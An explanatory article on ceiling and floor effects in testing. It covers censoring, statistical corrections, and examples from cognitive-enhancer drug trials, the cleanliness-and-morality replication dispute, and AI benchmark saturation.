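# Ceiling and floor effects: when a test is too easy or too hard to measure a difference

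## What are ceiling and floor effects, and what do they do to a comparison?

A ceiling effect occurs when scores cluster at or near the top of a measure, so the measure records no differences above that point. A floor effect occurs when scores cluster at or near the bottom, so the measure records no differences below that point. Either effect can make groups that differ look alike, whether they are schoolchildren, patients or AI models.

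A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to measure the differences between people. If a roomful of accountants takes a primary-school arithmetic quiz, nearly all of them will get 20 out of 20, even though some are far quicker and surer than others. A floor effect occurs when the test is too hard. If a class of ten-year-olds takes a university calculus exam, nearly all of them will get zero, including the child who is two years ahead of the rest. In both cases the recorded mark differs from the true score, which is the level a person would show on a measure with no upper or lower limit. The accountants also have almost no headroom, which is the distance between present scores and the highest score the test can yield.

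No fixed share of top scores defines a ceiling effect, but clinical researchers often use 15%. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients in Japan with spinal fractures, counted a ceiling effect if more than 15% of patients had the maximum score on a scale of everyday functioning. This threshold is for flagging questionnaires, and a lower share is not necessarily safe. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor*, found badly wrong results in simulated data with only 10% of scores at the limit.

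### Limits that do not come from the test

Sometimes a score levels off because the person has reached their own limit. A typist who levels off at 90 words a minute after years of practice has a true score of 90, and a different test would not show a higher speed. Psychologists call this a performance asymptote. Wang and Li distinguish it from a ceiling effect because the score is a true value, whereas a score at a test's ceiling stands in for some higher value. Natural zeros are also true values. In *Floor and ceiling effects*, Haqiqatkhah (2025) gives the example of people who record how much alcohol they drink each day. Many of the entries are zero because the person drank nothing that day. A sleep diary whose top answer is "10 hours or more", by contrast, does put a ceiling on the scores of long sleepers.

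Pharmacologists use "ceiling effect" differently, to mean a limit in the drug rather than in the test. Some painkillers bring more relief as the dose rises, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, a larger dose adds nothing, even if the patient is still in pain and the pain scale has room to record an improvement.

A narrow sample can also look like a ceiling effect. If a university admits only very able students, their marks on a reasoning test might all fall between 80 and 86 out of 100. The spread is small because the students are alike, even though the test could have recorded a 95. A narrow sample becomes a problem when its scores crowd the limit of the scale, which can happen because of how researchers sample. Haqiqatkhah points out that if researchers measure anxiety only during panic attacks, the answers will crowd the top of the scale, though the same people, asked at more or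 less random moments, would generally crowd the bottom. A ceiling effect therefore always depends on both the test and the people taking it. Researchers can check for one by giving the top scorers harder material and seeing whether their scores spread out.

### Why difficulty matters, item by item

Suppose 100 people attempt one question. If 50 pass, the question separates each of them from each of the 50 who failed, or 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of people. If 95 pass, it separates 95 × 5 = 475 pairs. If everyone passes, it separates none. For two-valued scores like these, *Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) uses the general formula √(p(1 − p)) for the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), where p is the share of people who pass. The standard deviation is largest when p = 0.5 and zero when everyone passes or everyone fails.

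In the simplest standard model of test performance, a taker's chance of passing an item rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. The curve is steepest where the chance is one half, so a small gain in ability changes the chance most there. In this model, the information an item gives about a taker's ability equals the same expression, p(1 − p), where p is now that taker's own chance of passing. This is 0.25 for someone with an even chance and 0.0475 for someone who passes such items 95% of the time. A tester would need about five of these easy items to learn as much about the taker as from one item the taker has an even chance of passing.

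Guessing raises the floor. On a 40-question test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get 10 right on average, and will usually score between about 5 and 15. Someone who knows four of the answers and guesses the rest will average 13, well inside that range. The useful part of the scale therefore starts some way above 10, even though the printed scale starts at 0. Guessing also raises the pass rate at which an item is most informative, because some passes are now due to luck. In the usual extension of the model, a four-option item is most informative about takers who pass it roughly 68% of the time, compared with 50% without guessing. The best item for a given taker is therefore somewhat easier than it would be without guessing.

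### What a ceiling does to an average

The rule behind a hard ceiling fits on one line:

observed score = the smaller of the true score and the ceiling

When a test has a floor, the recorded score is the larger of the true score and the floor. Statisticians call this censoring, which means recording every true score beyond a limit as the limit.

In a hypothetical trial, the untreated controls' true scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The treatment adds half a point to the true score of everyone who receives it, so the treated group has a true mean of 0.5 and the same spread. The test has a ceiling of 0.842, and 20% of controls have true scores above it. The test records a true score of 0.3 as 0.3 and a true score of 1.4 as 0.842.

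| | True mean | Recorded mean | True SD | Recorded SD | Share at ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0.00 | −0.11 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 20% |
| Treated | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 37% |

The recorded difference is about 0.36. More than a quarter of the benefit is lost because the treatment moved more people past the ceiling, where the test can't record further improvement. Yet Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups, falls only from 0.50 to about 0.47, because the ceiling also reduces the spread of scores, which nearly offsets the smaller difference. A moderate ceiling can therefore leave a significance test almost unaffected while the gain in points is badly understated.

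The ceiling doesn't change the medians in this example. Half of the treated group scores below 0.5, which is under the ceiling, so the two medians are still 0 and 0.5. *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of cognition and age, reports a similar pattern in simulated scores, where a cap lowered the mean and distorted the variance but affected the median less. The median is no longer protected once half of a group is at the limit.

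On any bounded scale, scores have less room to vary when their mean is near a limit. Fünderich and colleagues show that the largest possible standard deviation shrinks as the mean approaches either end of a rating scale, and they calculate how this affects statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. Their example is a half-point difference on a seven-point scale, with 192 people in all and answers as scattered as the scale permits. With both means near the middle, a t-test (the standard comparison of two means) would detect the difference less than 25% of the time. With one mean at the very top and the other half a point below, it would do so about 80% of the time. Being near the limit therefore doesn't in itself make a difference harder to detect, as long as the recorded difference stays the same size, but a ceiling usually shrinks it.

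### Differences that the ceiling creates

Besides shrinking an effect, a ceiling can cause a worse error by creating a false interaction. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. Suppose the ceiling stays at 0.842 and two groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, get the same half-point boost, one starting from a true mean of −1 and the other from +1. The weaker group's recorded mean rises by about 0.47 and the stronger group's by about 0.17. The treatment appears to help weak performers nearly three times as much as strong ones, but the ceiling created the entire difference. Trials of cognitive enhancers in people who already perform well are exposed to this error.

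Wang and Li measured how often an ordinary regression produces such a false finding. They simulated 100 people with a pre-test and a post-test on the same capped scale, plus a third variable that had no effect on the link between the two tests. With 20% of pre-test scores at the ceiling and a correlation of 0.3 between the pre-test and the third variable, the regression found a statistically significant interaction in 80.3% of runs, compared with the expected rate of about 5%. The conditions were harsh because the ceiling applied to both tests and the post-test scores were more spread out, which put about a third of them at the ceiling. Even without the correlation, the rate was 62.5%.

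A ceiling can also make two groups with equal true means appear different if one group's scores are more spread out. For example, both groups might have a true mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other. In the wider group, 29% of people exceed the ceiling, some by a lot, and the test records all of their scores as 0.842, while very low scores stay as they are. The recorded means are −0.11 and −0.27, so the wider group appears to score 0.16 lower. With a floor at −0.842 instead of the ceiling, it would appear to score 0.16 higher.

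Wang and Li got the same spurious −0.16 in simulated before-and-after data where the scores were more spread out at the second test. Larger samples made a false positive more likely because they estimated the spurious difference more precisely. With 20% of first-test scores at the ceiling and no true change, the ordinary t-test indicated a change in 17.5% of runs with 50 people and in 91.9% of runs with 500.

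### Four ways to handle scores at the limit

That work extends a simulation study that Liu and Wang published online in 2020. To see what researchers do in practice, Liu and Wang first searched a database and found 397 articles from a five-year span that mentioned ceiling or floor effects. They reviewed 96 from prominent psychology and education journals. Of the 33 that used t-tests, 19 analysed scores at the ceiling or floor as if they were true scores; of the 50 that used analysis of variance, which compares several means at once, 35 did. Many of these researchers mentioned the ceiling only in the discussion, as a possible reason for finding nothing. Others had adjusted the experiment, for instance by dropping measures that hit a limit in pilot work, and a few (four of the t-test articles, five of the others) discarded the scores at the limit.

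Liu and Wang then simulated data with known group differences. Each data set for the t-test had two groups of 25 to 500 people, a true difference of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations, and a ceiling reached by 10%, 20% or 30% of the reference group. The groups' spreads were either equal or in a ratio of 1 to 1.5. They ran each combination 1,000 times and compared four methods.

Censored regression, also called the Tobit model after the economist James Tobin, treats a score at the ceiling as "at least this much". It estimates the means and the spread by finding the values that make the data most probable. The calculation uses the height of the normal curve at each score below the ceiling, and the area under the curve from the ceiling upwards for each score at the ceiling.

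Liu and Wang's method, a truncated-normal correction, assumes the true scores are normal and estimates each group's true mean and standard deviation separately. In the worked example, the 80% of controls below the ceiling have a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.76. Since the other 20% are at the ceiling, the ceiling must lie 0.842 standard deviations above the true mean. The only normal curve that fits all three figures has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method then compares the groups with a t-test that uses each group's corrected mean and standard deviation and allows for unequal variances.

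| Method | Treatment of a score at the ceiling | Highest false-positive rate with a 20% ceiling and unequal spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the limit | An exact value | 33.3% |
| Discard limit scores | Deleted | 93.3% |
| Censored regression | "At least this much", with one spread for both groups | 11.4% |
| Truncated-normal correction | Counted towards the share at the ceiling, with a spread for each group | Within 2.5–7.5% |

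Discarding everyone at the ceiling is the worst of the four options, though it may feel cautious. In the example with equal true means and unequal spreads, it leaves means of −0.35 and −0.72, a false gap more than twice as large as the one from doing nothing. It also hides part of a real effect. In the treatment example, the measured difference falls to about 0.26, when the true difference is 0.50.

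Ignoring the limit did much less harm when the spreads were equal. False positives stayed at the normal rate, and Cohen's d was off by at most 7.5% with up to 20% of scores at the ceiling. But with a true effect of 0.5 and 20% of scores at the ceiling, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference in raw points contained the true difference in as few as 57.2% of runs, instead of the expected 95%.

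Standard censored regression did less well because it assumes that both groups have the same spread. Wang and Li drop that assumption in their version for before-and-after data, and its false-positive rate stayed near 5% throughout. In their real example, 96 young adults tried to recall a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third of them got full marks the first time, and 42% did the second time. The ordinary t-test estimated the gain at 0.18 words (p = 0.094), while censored regression estimated it at 0.38 (p = 0.045). The doubling of the estimate matters more here than the p-value narrowly crossing 0.05. Censored regression can also fail to produce an answer. In tests for an interaction, which are harder, one of the two fitting procedures failed in up to 18% of runs under some conditions, and it also failed on the data from these 96 people.

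The truncated-normal correction and censored regression both assume that the true scores in each group follow a normal curve, including the unobserved part above the ceiling. Both methods did poorly when Liu and Wang tested them on skewed data. The correction can also be unreliable with small groups. In a three-group comparison with 25 people per group and a 30% ceiling, its false-positive rate reached 18%.

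### Ranks and transformed scores

The ceiling described so far is hard, meaning that scores are exact up to the limit and then stop. Many measures have a soft ceiling, where equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score near the top. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated soft limits, prompted by a dispute over whether a ceiling had spoiled the replication of an experiment on cleanliness and moral judgement. They drew scores from six families of distributions, kept the underlying difference between two groups of 50 constant, and moved both groups step by step towards the limit, repeating each setting 10,000 times.

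One remedy they tried was to transform the scores before the t-test. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)) for a score expressed as a proportion p, stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. The plain logarithm stretches the scale near a floor at zero. They also tried a rank test, which replaces each score with its place in the order. Ranks are appealing because a ceiling or floor can make two people tie but can never reverse their order.

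Transformed scores did best with continuous measures, if the transformation suited the way the limit worked. Rank tests usually came close behind, and they did best on one family of whole-number scores, where they detected the difference up to 25 percentage points more often than a t-test on logit scores. The trimmed t-test, which drops the most extreme scores in each group, was consistently the worst. This agrees with Liu and Wang's result on discarding scores, because the tails hold much of the evidence. The exact gaps between methods deserve little weight, since Šimkovic and Träuble say that other settings could have made them larger or smaller.

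All of these methods lost power as scores bunched up near the floor. A Bayesian t-test, which weighs the evidence for equality against the evidence for a difference, increasingly favoured equality in every family of distributions, although the groups differed throughout. For several families, the confidence interval narrowed while its centre moved towards zero. Either result would make a researcher more confident in a wrong answer. Real interactions also tended to disappear.

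### When nearly everyone is at the limit

Every correction for a ceiling extrapolates by fitting a curve to the scores below the ceiling and using the curve's assumed shape to fill in the rest. If 20% of people are at the ceiling, the curve can be estimated from the other 80%. If 49 people out of 50 have full marks and the true scores are normal, the true mean must lie about two standard deviations above the ceiling, but the one remaining score is hardly enough to estimate the standard deviation. A mean 2 points above the ceiling with a standard deviation of 1 fits the share at the ceiling, and so does a mean 10 points above it with a standard deviation of 5. If all 50 have full marks, any sufficiently high mean fits. Two groups in which everyone has full marks would therefore have the same scores whether their true means were equal or far apart.

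Testing more people would help a little by adding a few more scores below the limit, but those scores come from the extreme lower tail. The answer would then depend on the assumption that the unseen 98% follow the same curve as the visible 2%, which no score in the data can test. Šimkovic and Träuble conclude that good analysis can at best replace a confident wrong answer with an appropriately uncertain one, and that only changing the measure can do better. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of questionnaires for joint-replacement patients, similarly recommends that researchers planning a study prefer an instrument without such limits, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios".

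## When an experiment finds no effect, was the test too easy?

When an experiment finds no effect, researchers often suggest that there was one but a ceiling hid it. Anyone who has the scores can check whether this is true. Trials of "smart drugs" in healthy students are a good example because students do very well on standard tests of memory and attention. Psychologists designed many of these tests to detect illness.

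### Full marks for everyone

Batistela, Bueno and colleagues (2016), in *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, gave 36 young men from well-regarded Brazilian universities a single capsule containing placebo or 10, 20 or 40 mg of methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. Each group had nine men. Ninety minutes later, they began a long battery of tests. On the test of sustained attention, which required responding to a target over a long period, the average number correct was 64 in all four groups, with a standard deviation of 0. Every man got full marks, so the number correct could not have shown a benefit of any size.

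Other measures had room for improvement. The sustained attention test also recorded reaction times, which could have been shorter but did not differ reliably between the groups. In a task that mixed sums with words to remember, the groups recalled between 56% and 67% of the words in the right order. On a story-recall test, the placebo group had the highest average. A ceiling therefore explains the attention count and perhaps a few other results, such as those on the easy half of a planning test, where three of the groups had perfect scores. It can't explain why the drug showed no benefit on any measure.

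Small groups can explain why an experiment finds no effect. The men on 20 mg recalled 67% of the words in order and the men on placebo 56%, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, yet the comparison of the four groups was far from significant (p = 0.59). With nine people in each of two groups, a t-test has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true benefit of half a standard deviation. For an 80% chance, the true benefit would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a single pill.

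Batistela and colleagues gave two explanations for finding no effect, which a harder test could tell apart. The attention tests may have been too easy for educated people, in which case the drug may have helped without the tests detecting it. Or stimulants may help only when the brain is working below its best, in which case the drug could not have helped these men, who were able, well rested and already at their own limit.

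### Adding harder levels

In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, Müller, Rowe and colleagues (2013) deliberately made their tests harder. They gave 64 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 200 mg of modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, and predicted that any benefit would appear at the hardest levels. In their test of spatial working memory, people search for tokens hidden in boxes on a screen and make an error if they return to a box where they have already found one. Earlier studies with easier versions had found no benefit from modafinil in healthy people, so Müller and colleagues added problems with 10 boxes.

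On the 10-box problems, the placebo group made 17.2 errors on average and the modafinil group 10.0. The benefit depended on difficulty (p = 0.005 for the interaction). It also depended on difficulty in a planning test, in which people work out in their heads how many moves it takes to rearrange coloured balls (p = 0.007). The gap was widest on six-move problems, where the placebo group needed 1.7 attempts on average to find the answer and the modafinil group 1.4. Müller and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier studies of working memory had been at the ceiling.

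The result fits that explanation, but several details make it weaker evidence. Problems with 12 boxes are harder than those with 10, yet the difference there was not significant. The paper's text gives p = 0.045 for the 10-box result while its table gives 0.008, and the published means and standard deviations fit 0.045. The table lists 17 outcomes, each tested at the 0.05 level, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance if the drug had no effect. Müller and colleagues also state that they used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach, although 0.045 is what a two-tailed test gives.

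They also suggested that a ceiling might explain why modafinil did not improve performance on a test of learning which pattern belongs in which place, even though they had added a harder level to that test too. But people made 18 to 20 errors on average, with standard deviations of about 15, so many of them had plenty of room to improve. If researchers make a test harder, still find no effect and still blame a ceiling, it is hard to see what result would count against that explanation.

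Even taken at face value, a larger benefit at harder levels doesn't show that modafinil helps only with hard problems. The same false interaction as in the examples above would appear if it helped equally at every level but people were already at the ceiling on the easy ones.

A review by Battleday and Brem (2015), *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*, found a similar pattern across many studies. Most studies that used basic tests found that modafinil improved planning and similar skills, but only half found that it improved attention, and only half that it improved learning and memory. Studies that used more complex tests consistently found benefits. Ceilings on the basic tests would produce this pattern, but so would a drug that mainly makes people more willing to persist, if persistence helps more on complex tests.

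However, the average benefit is small. Kredlow and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, pooled 19 trials of single doses and estimated the benefit at 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.15. A trial comparing two separate groups would need nearly 1,600 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Most trials of modafinil would therefore fail to detect it even if their tests had no ceiling.

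Ceilings may have shrunk this average, but they would have to be severe, because the moderate ceiling in the earlier worked example barely changed the standardised difference. Psychiatric patients tend to score lower on these tests, which leaves them more room to improve, so a widespread ceiling should have made the drug look better in patients than in healthy people. Kredlow and colleagues found no significant difference in the drug's effect between the two groups.

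### Trials with room to improve

A pilot test can show before a trial begins whether scores will have room to rise or fall. In *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students studied four short texts and took an exam on them the next day. One group took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebo. The researchers had tried out the texts and the study time beforehand to keep scores away from both ends of the scale. This worked, as the three groups averaged between 37.8 and 40.9 points out of 72.

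The drug had no significant effect on exam scores, and a ceiling can't be the reason, because the pilot led to an exam that left room for scores to rise. Students who took the drug before the exam averaged 3.1 points more than those on placebo, and the published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +8 points. With only about 25 students in each group, the trial could not rule out a useful benefit.

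*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a much harder task, the knapsack problem. A person sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pack the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. On four days at least a week apart, forty people took methylphenidate, dexamphetamine, modafinil and placebo, one each day, in random order. Each day they attempted eight problems twice. Overall they found the best solution 50.3% of the time.

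The drugs did not increase that share. The estimated effect was a decrease, though not a significant one (p = 0.11). The value people packed fell slightly but significantly (p = 0.02). People also worked harder, spending about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dexamphetamine, and moving more items in and out of the knapsack on both drugs. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were smaller and not significant. With all three drugs, the average move added less value than with placebo.

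The drop in value was tiny, about a third of a percentage point if the estimate uses the same scale as the paper's charts, which show value as a fraction of the maximum. Half of all attempts reached that maximum, so this measure also has a ceiling. But the share of correct solutions had ample room to rise and did not. If the benefits that Müller and colleagues found at their hardest levels extended to difficult problems in general, this experiment should have shown some sign of them.

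### Why weaker performers seem to gain more

Several trials of cognitive-enhancing drugs have found that people who start with low scores gain the most. *Cognitive enhancement by drugs in health and disease* (Husain and Mehta, 2011) describes studies in which methylphenidate and related drugs improved some kinds of memory in people with poor working memory but could impair people with good working memory. One explanation involves dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Working memory is worse when the front of the brain has too little or too much dopamine, so a drug that raises dopamine could help people who start with low levels and harm those who start with high levels.

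As the earlier examples showed, a ceiling can produce part of this pattern with no such biology. So can regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. Suppose people take a test once on placebo and once on a drug that does nothing, and the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7. People who scored one standard deviation above average on placebo were partly lucky, so on the drug they will average only 0.7 standard deviations above. People who scored one standard deviation below will average 0.7 below. The drug therefore seems to lower the high scores by 0.3 standard deviations and raise the low scores by the same amount. Across everyone, the correlation between the placebo score and the apparent gain is −√((1 − 0.7)/2), or about −0.39.

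When researchers check whether a drug's effect depends on baseline scores, they can take the baseline from a separate test. *The effect of fampridine on working memory* (Papassotiropoulos, Freytag and colleagues, 2024) did this with a drug that improves walking in multiple sclerosis. Forty-three healthy adults took fampridine for three and a half days and placebo for another three and a half. The test was to spot when a letter matched the one three places earlier. Fampridine had no effect on average (p = 0.87), but people with lower baseline scores, measured on a different day, gained more (a correlation of −0.37).

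A ceiling is an unlikely cause, because the average score was about 1.5, and the same people scored above 3.5 on an easy version. Practice is harder to dismiss, because the baseline came from the placebo half of the trial. People who had placebo first were less practised at baseline and more practised by the time they took the drug, which alone would make low baselines go with larger gains. The split into three groups by baseline was also made after the fact, and the benefit in the lowest group is based on 15 people.

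A drug effect that changes direction is stronger evidence of a real dependence on baseline, because a hard ceiling can shrink a gain to nothing but can't turn it into a loss. In *Methylphenidate enhances or impairs the cognitive control of Pavlovian bias*, Geurts, den Ouden and colleagues (2026) studied how much people's choices were influenced by irrelevant pictures they had learned to associate with winning or losing money. Methylphenidate had no average effect on this influence in 100 healthy people, but it weakened the influence in those with a low working-memory span and strengthened it in those with a high one (p = 0.002 for the interaction). The researchers measured span with a separate test before giving the drug, so regression to the mean is not a plausible cause either. The team had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, but in the same 100 people, so an independent group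 has yet to confirm it.

The dopamine explanation is also less certain than the pattern. Early brain scans suggested that people with better working memory make more dopamine, but *Neuropharmacology of language* notes that a later scanning study of 100 people did not replicate the link.

Bowman and colleagues also report a reversal. People whose moves added more value than average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. The researchers reject regression to the mean as an explanation because the order of the drugs was random. Random order guards against practice effects, but it doesn't remove luck from the placebo scores. Luck alone would only pull the correlation between two sessions towards zero, however, so a truly negative correlation would need another cause. A second placebo session would have shown how much people's positions shift when no drug is involved. Scores on standard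 tests of memory and reaction time also did not predict how the drugs affected anyone's knapsack performance, which fits poorly with a general theory of baseline ability.

A trial could separate all three explanations by measuring everyone's baseline first and then randomly assigning people to drug or placebo. Regression to the mean would raise weak scorers' results equally in both groups, so comparing the groups would cancel it out. The outcome test would have to be hard enough that even the best performers fell well short of full marks. If weak performers still gained more from the drug than strong ones, the difference would be real. Researchers have to test the same people repeatedly to find out whether particular individuals respond differently. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* reports stable differences, though in only 11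 people, all sleep-deprived.

### The cleanliness dispute

Psychologists' most public argument about a ceiling effect was over the cleanliness study that prompted Šimkovic and Träuble's simulations. In 2008 Simone Schnall and two colleagues reported that people judged six moral dilemmas, such as keeping the money from a lost wallet, less harshly after unscrambling sentences with words about cleanliness. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations. In a second experiment, people who washed their hands also judged the dilemmas less harshly, by 0.85 standard deviations.

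Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments with samples large enough to detect effects of that size more than 99% of the time, and found no effect. In the first experiment, the average ratings were 6.48 without the cleanliness words and 6.45 with them, on a scale from 0 to 9. In the second, both averages were 5.65, on a scale from 1 to 7.

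In *Clean Data*, Schnall replied that a ceiling had made these results inconclusive. About 41% of the ratings in the replications were the highest possible, compared with 23% in her own experiments. A ceiling can hide a fall as well as a rise, because on a scale that stops at 9, someone whose true rating drops from the equivalent of 12 to 10 will still choose 9. We can't tell from these percentages how large an effect the ceiling could have hidden.

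Johnson and colleagues' rejoinder included a better test of whether the ratings could register differences between groups. They did in both replications, where women judged the dilemmas more harshly than men, by 0.41 and 0.69 standard deviations. These differences were not far from the size of the effects Schnall had reported. Yarkoni, in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, adds that each person's average across the six dilemmas, the main outcome, was usually well below the maximum. He also points out that only one dilemma in Schnall's first experiment showed a significant effect by itself, and 70% of the ratings for that dilemma were at the top of the scale.

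Both sides made some weak arguments. Schnall found that her effect was smaller for dilemmas with more top ratings, but she divided each effect by the average ratings, which makes effects look smaller wherever ratings are high. When Simonsohn (2014) repeated the analysis without this division in *Ceiling Effects and Replications*, the pattern disappeared. Johnson and colleagues removed all the top ratings and still found no effect, but as Simonsohn notes, removing them makes any effect harder to detect.

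When Simonsohn used censored regression, the estimated effects in the replications were less than a twentieth of the original ones, with p-values above 0.8. Schnall objected that this method relies on assumptions about the ratings people would have given if the scale had gone higher. That is true, but most of the ratings were below the top of the scale, and they showed no effect either. In the second replication, about 60% of the ratings were between 4 and 6 on the seven-point scale, where the original effect had been largest. The two groups' ratings matched closely in that range.

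Another psychologist, Chris Fraley, simulated ratings with a similar ceiling and an effect as large as the original. According to Šimkovic and Träuble, an ordinary t-test detected the effect in 70% to 84% of runs, depending on the settings. So the ceiling reduced the replication's power, but the replication kept most of it. If both replications had power in that range, the chance that both would miss a real effect was about 3% to 9%.

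The original result was also uncertain. Replication Index's *Dr. Schnall's R-Index* (2014) points out that the first experiment had only 40 people and a p-value of 0.06, with a confidence interval from about zero to 1.47 standard deviations. A much smaller true effect could explain the failed replication without any ceiling. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience*, a page in a database of replications, lists two successes, one failure and one inconclusive result among other attempts. One of the successes had about as few top ratings as the original, which gives Schnall's argument some support. But when Johnson and colleagues ran the first experiment again online with 736 students, they found no effect, and their confidence interval excluded any softening of judgement larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. Schnall doubts that the sentence task works online.

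A better pilot could have prevented much of this argument. Schnall and other colleagues had chosen the six dilemmas to avoid floors and ceilings, but tested them on only eight people. If 40% of a population would give a dilemma the top rating, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that at most two of eight people will. A larger pilot among the Michigan students who took part in the replications would probably have revealed the problem in time to substitute milder dilemmas.

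## When does an AI benchmark stop telling models apart?

A pilot works for students because next term's students will be much like this term's, but AI models improve too quickly for a pilot to work. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule used to compare AI models, can be hard on release and close to its ceiling within a year. For example, SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software projects, and the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

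A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its effective maximum and their scores no longer reliably separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) distinguish saturation from matching human performance. If people average 70% on a test and five models score between 75% and 90%, every model beats the human average, but the test still ranks them.

Models can also bunch together at a low score. If the top five all get about 30%, the benchmark doesn't separate them, but it still has plenty of headroom, so a better model could spread the scores out again. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The models may share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or too crude to detect differences between them.

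Saturation also depends on which models are being compared. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected published scores in August 2026. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best leading model in their survey scored 94.1% and the best Indian model 78.7%, so the test still clearly separated them. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 98.6%, but the leading developers no longer report a score. Sarvam-105B's result is therefore evidence of competence, but it can't be used to measure how far the model is behind the leading ones.

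### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the gap that chance could produce. The calculation has four steps, where s is a model's score as a proportion and n is the number of questions:

1. The standard error of each score, its typical chance variation, is √(s(1 − s)/n).
2. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.
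3. R is the gap divided by its standard error.
4. The index is exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above 0.9.

By default, the calculation replaces n, the number of questions, with its square root. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full counts the largest would have tiny standard errors and rarely appear saturated. This choice makes a large difference. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the top model scores 95% and the fifth scores 92%.

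| | Counted as 20 questions (default) | Counted as 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 7.8 points | 1.7 points |
| R | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| Index | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Saturation | High | Low |

Even the low figure doesn't mean the ranking is reliable. A gap is usually called statistically significant when R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. With all 400 questions counted, the three-point gap is still not statistically significant.

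Both versions also leave out the fact that the models answer the same questions. The top model got 20 wrong and the fifth got 32 wrong. If the fifth model missed the same 20 questions plus 12 more, the difference is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0005). If the two models missed entirely different questions, luck is a reasonable explanation (p = 0.13). A leaderboard that publishes only total scores doesn't show how much the errors overlap.

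The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Scores of 32% and 29% on the same 400 questions give a default index of 0.96, higher than for 95% and 92%, because chance variation is larger near the middle of the scale. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores. They treat the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index alone can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

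### Sixty benchmarks compared

They calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, chosen mainly from those that AI developers use in their own reports and from widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. When the researchers varied the settings, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but only 18% to 48% of benchmarks kept the same label, depending on the setting. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore much more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

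When the researchers analysed all the factors together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant. Older benchmarks could saturate because developers keep tuning their models towards a fixed target, or because the questions leak into training data, but a comparison at one point in time can't establish the cause.

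The link with test size comes partly from how the index is calculated. If the benchmark in the example had 40,000 questions and the same two scores, its default index would fall from 0.86 to 0.23. A longer test does separate models better, so the advice to write more questions is sound, but we can learn little from the finding about which kinds of question keep separating models over time.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that benchmarks curated by experts resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones. Their examples include ARC-AGI, a family of abstract puzzles. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average and so had more time to saturate. The resistance also may not last. Agarwal and Jain report that by August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles.

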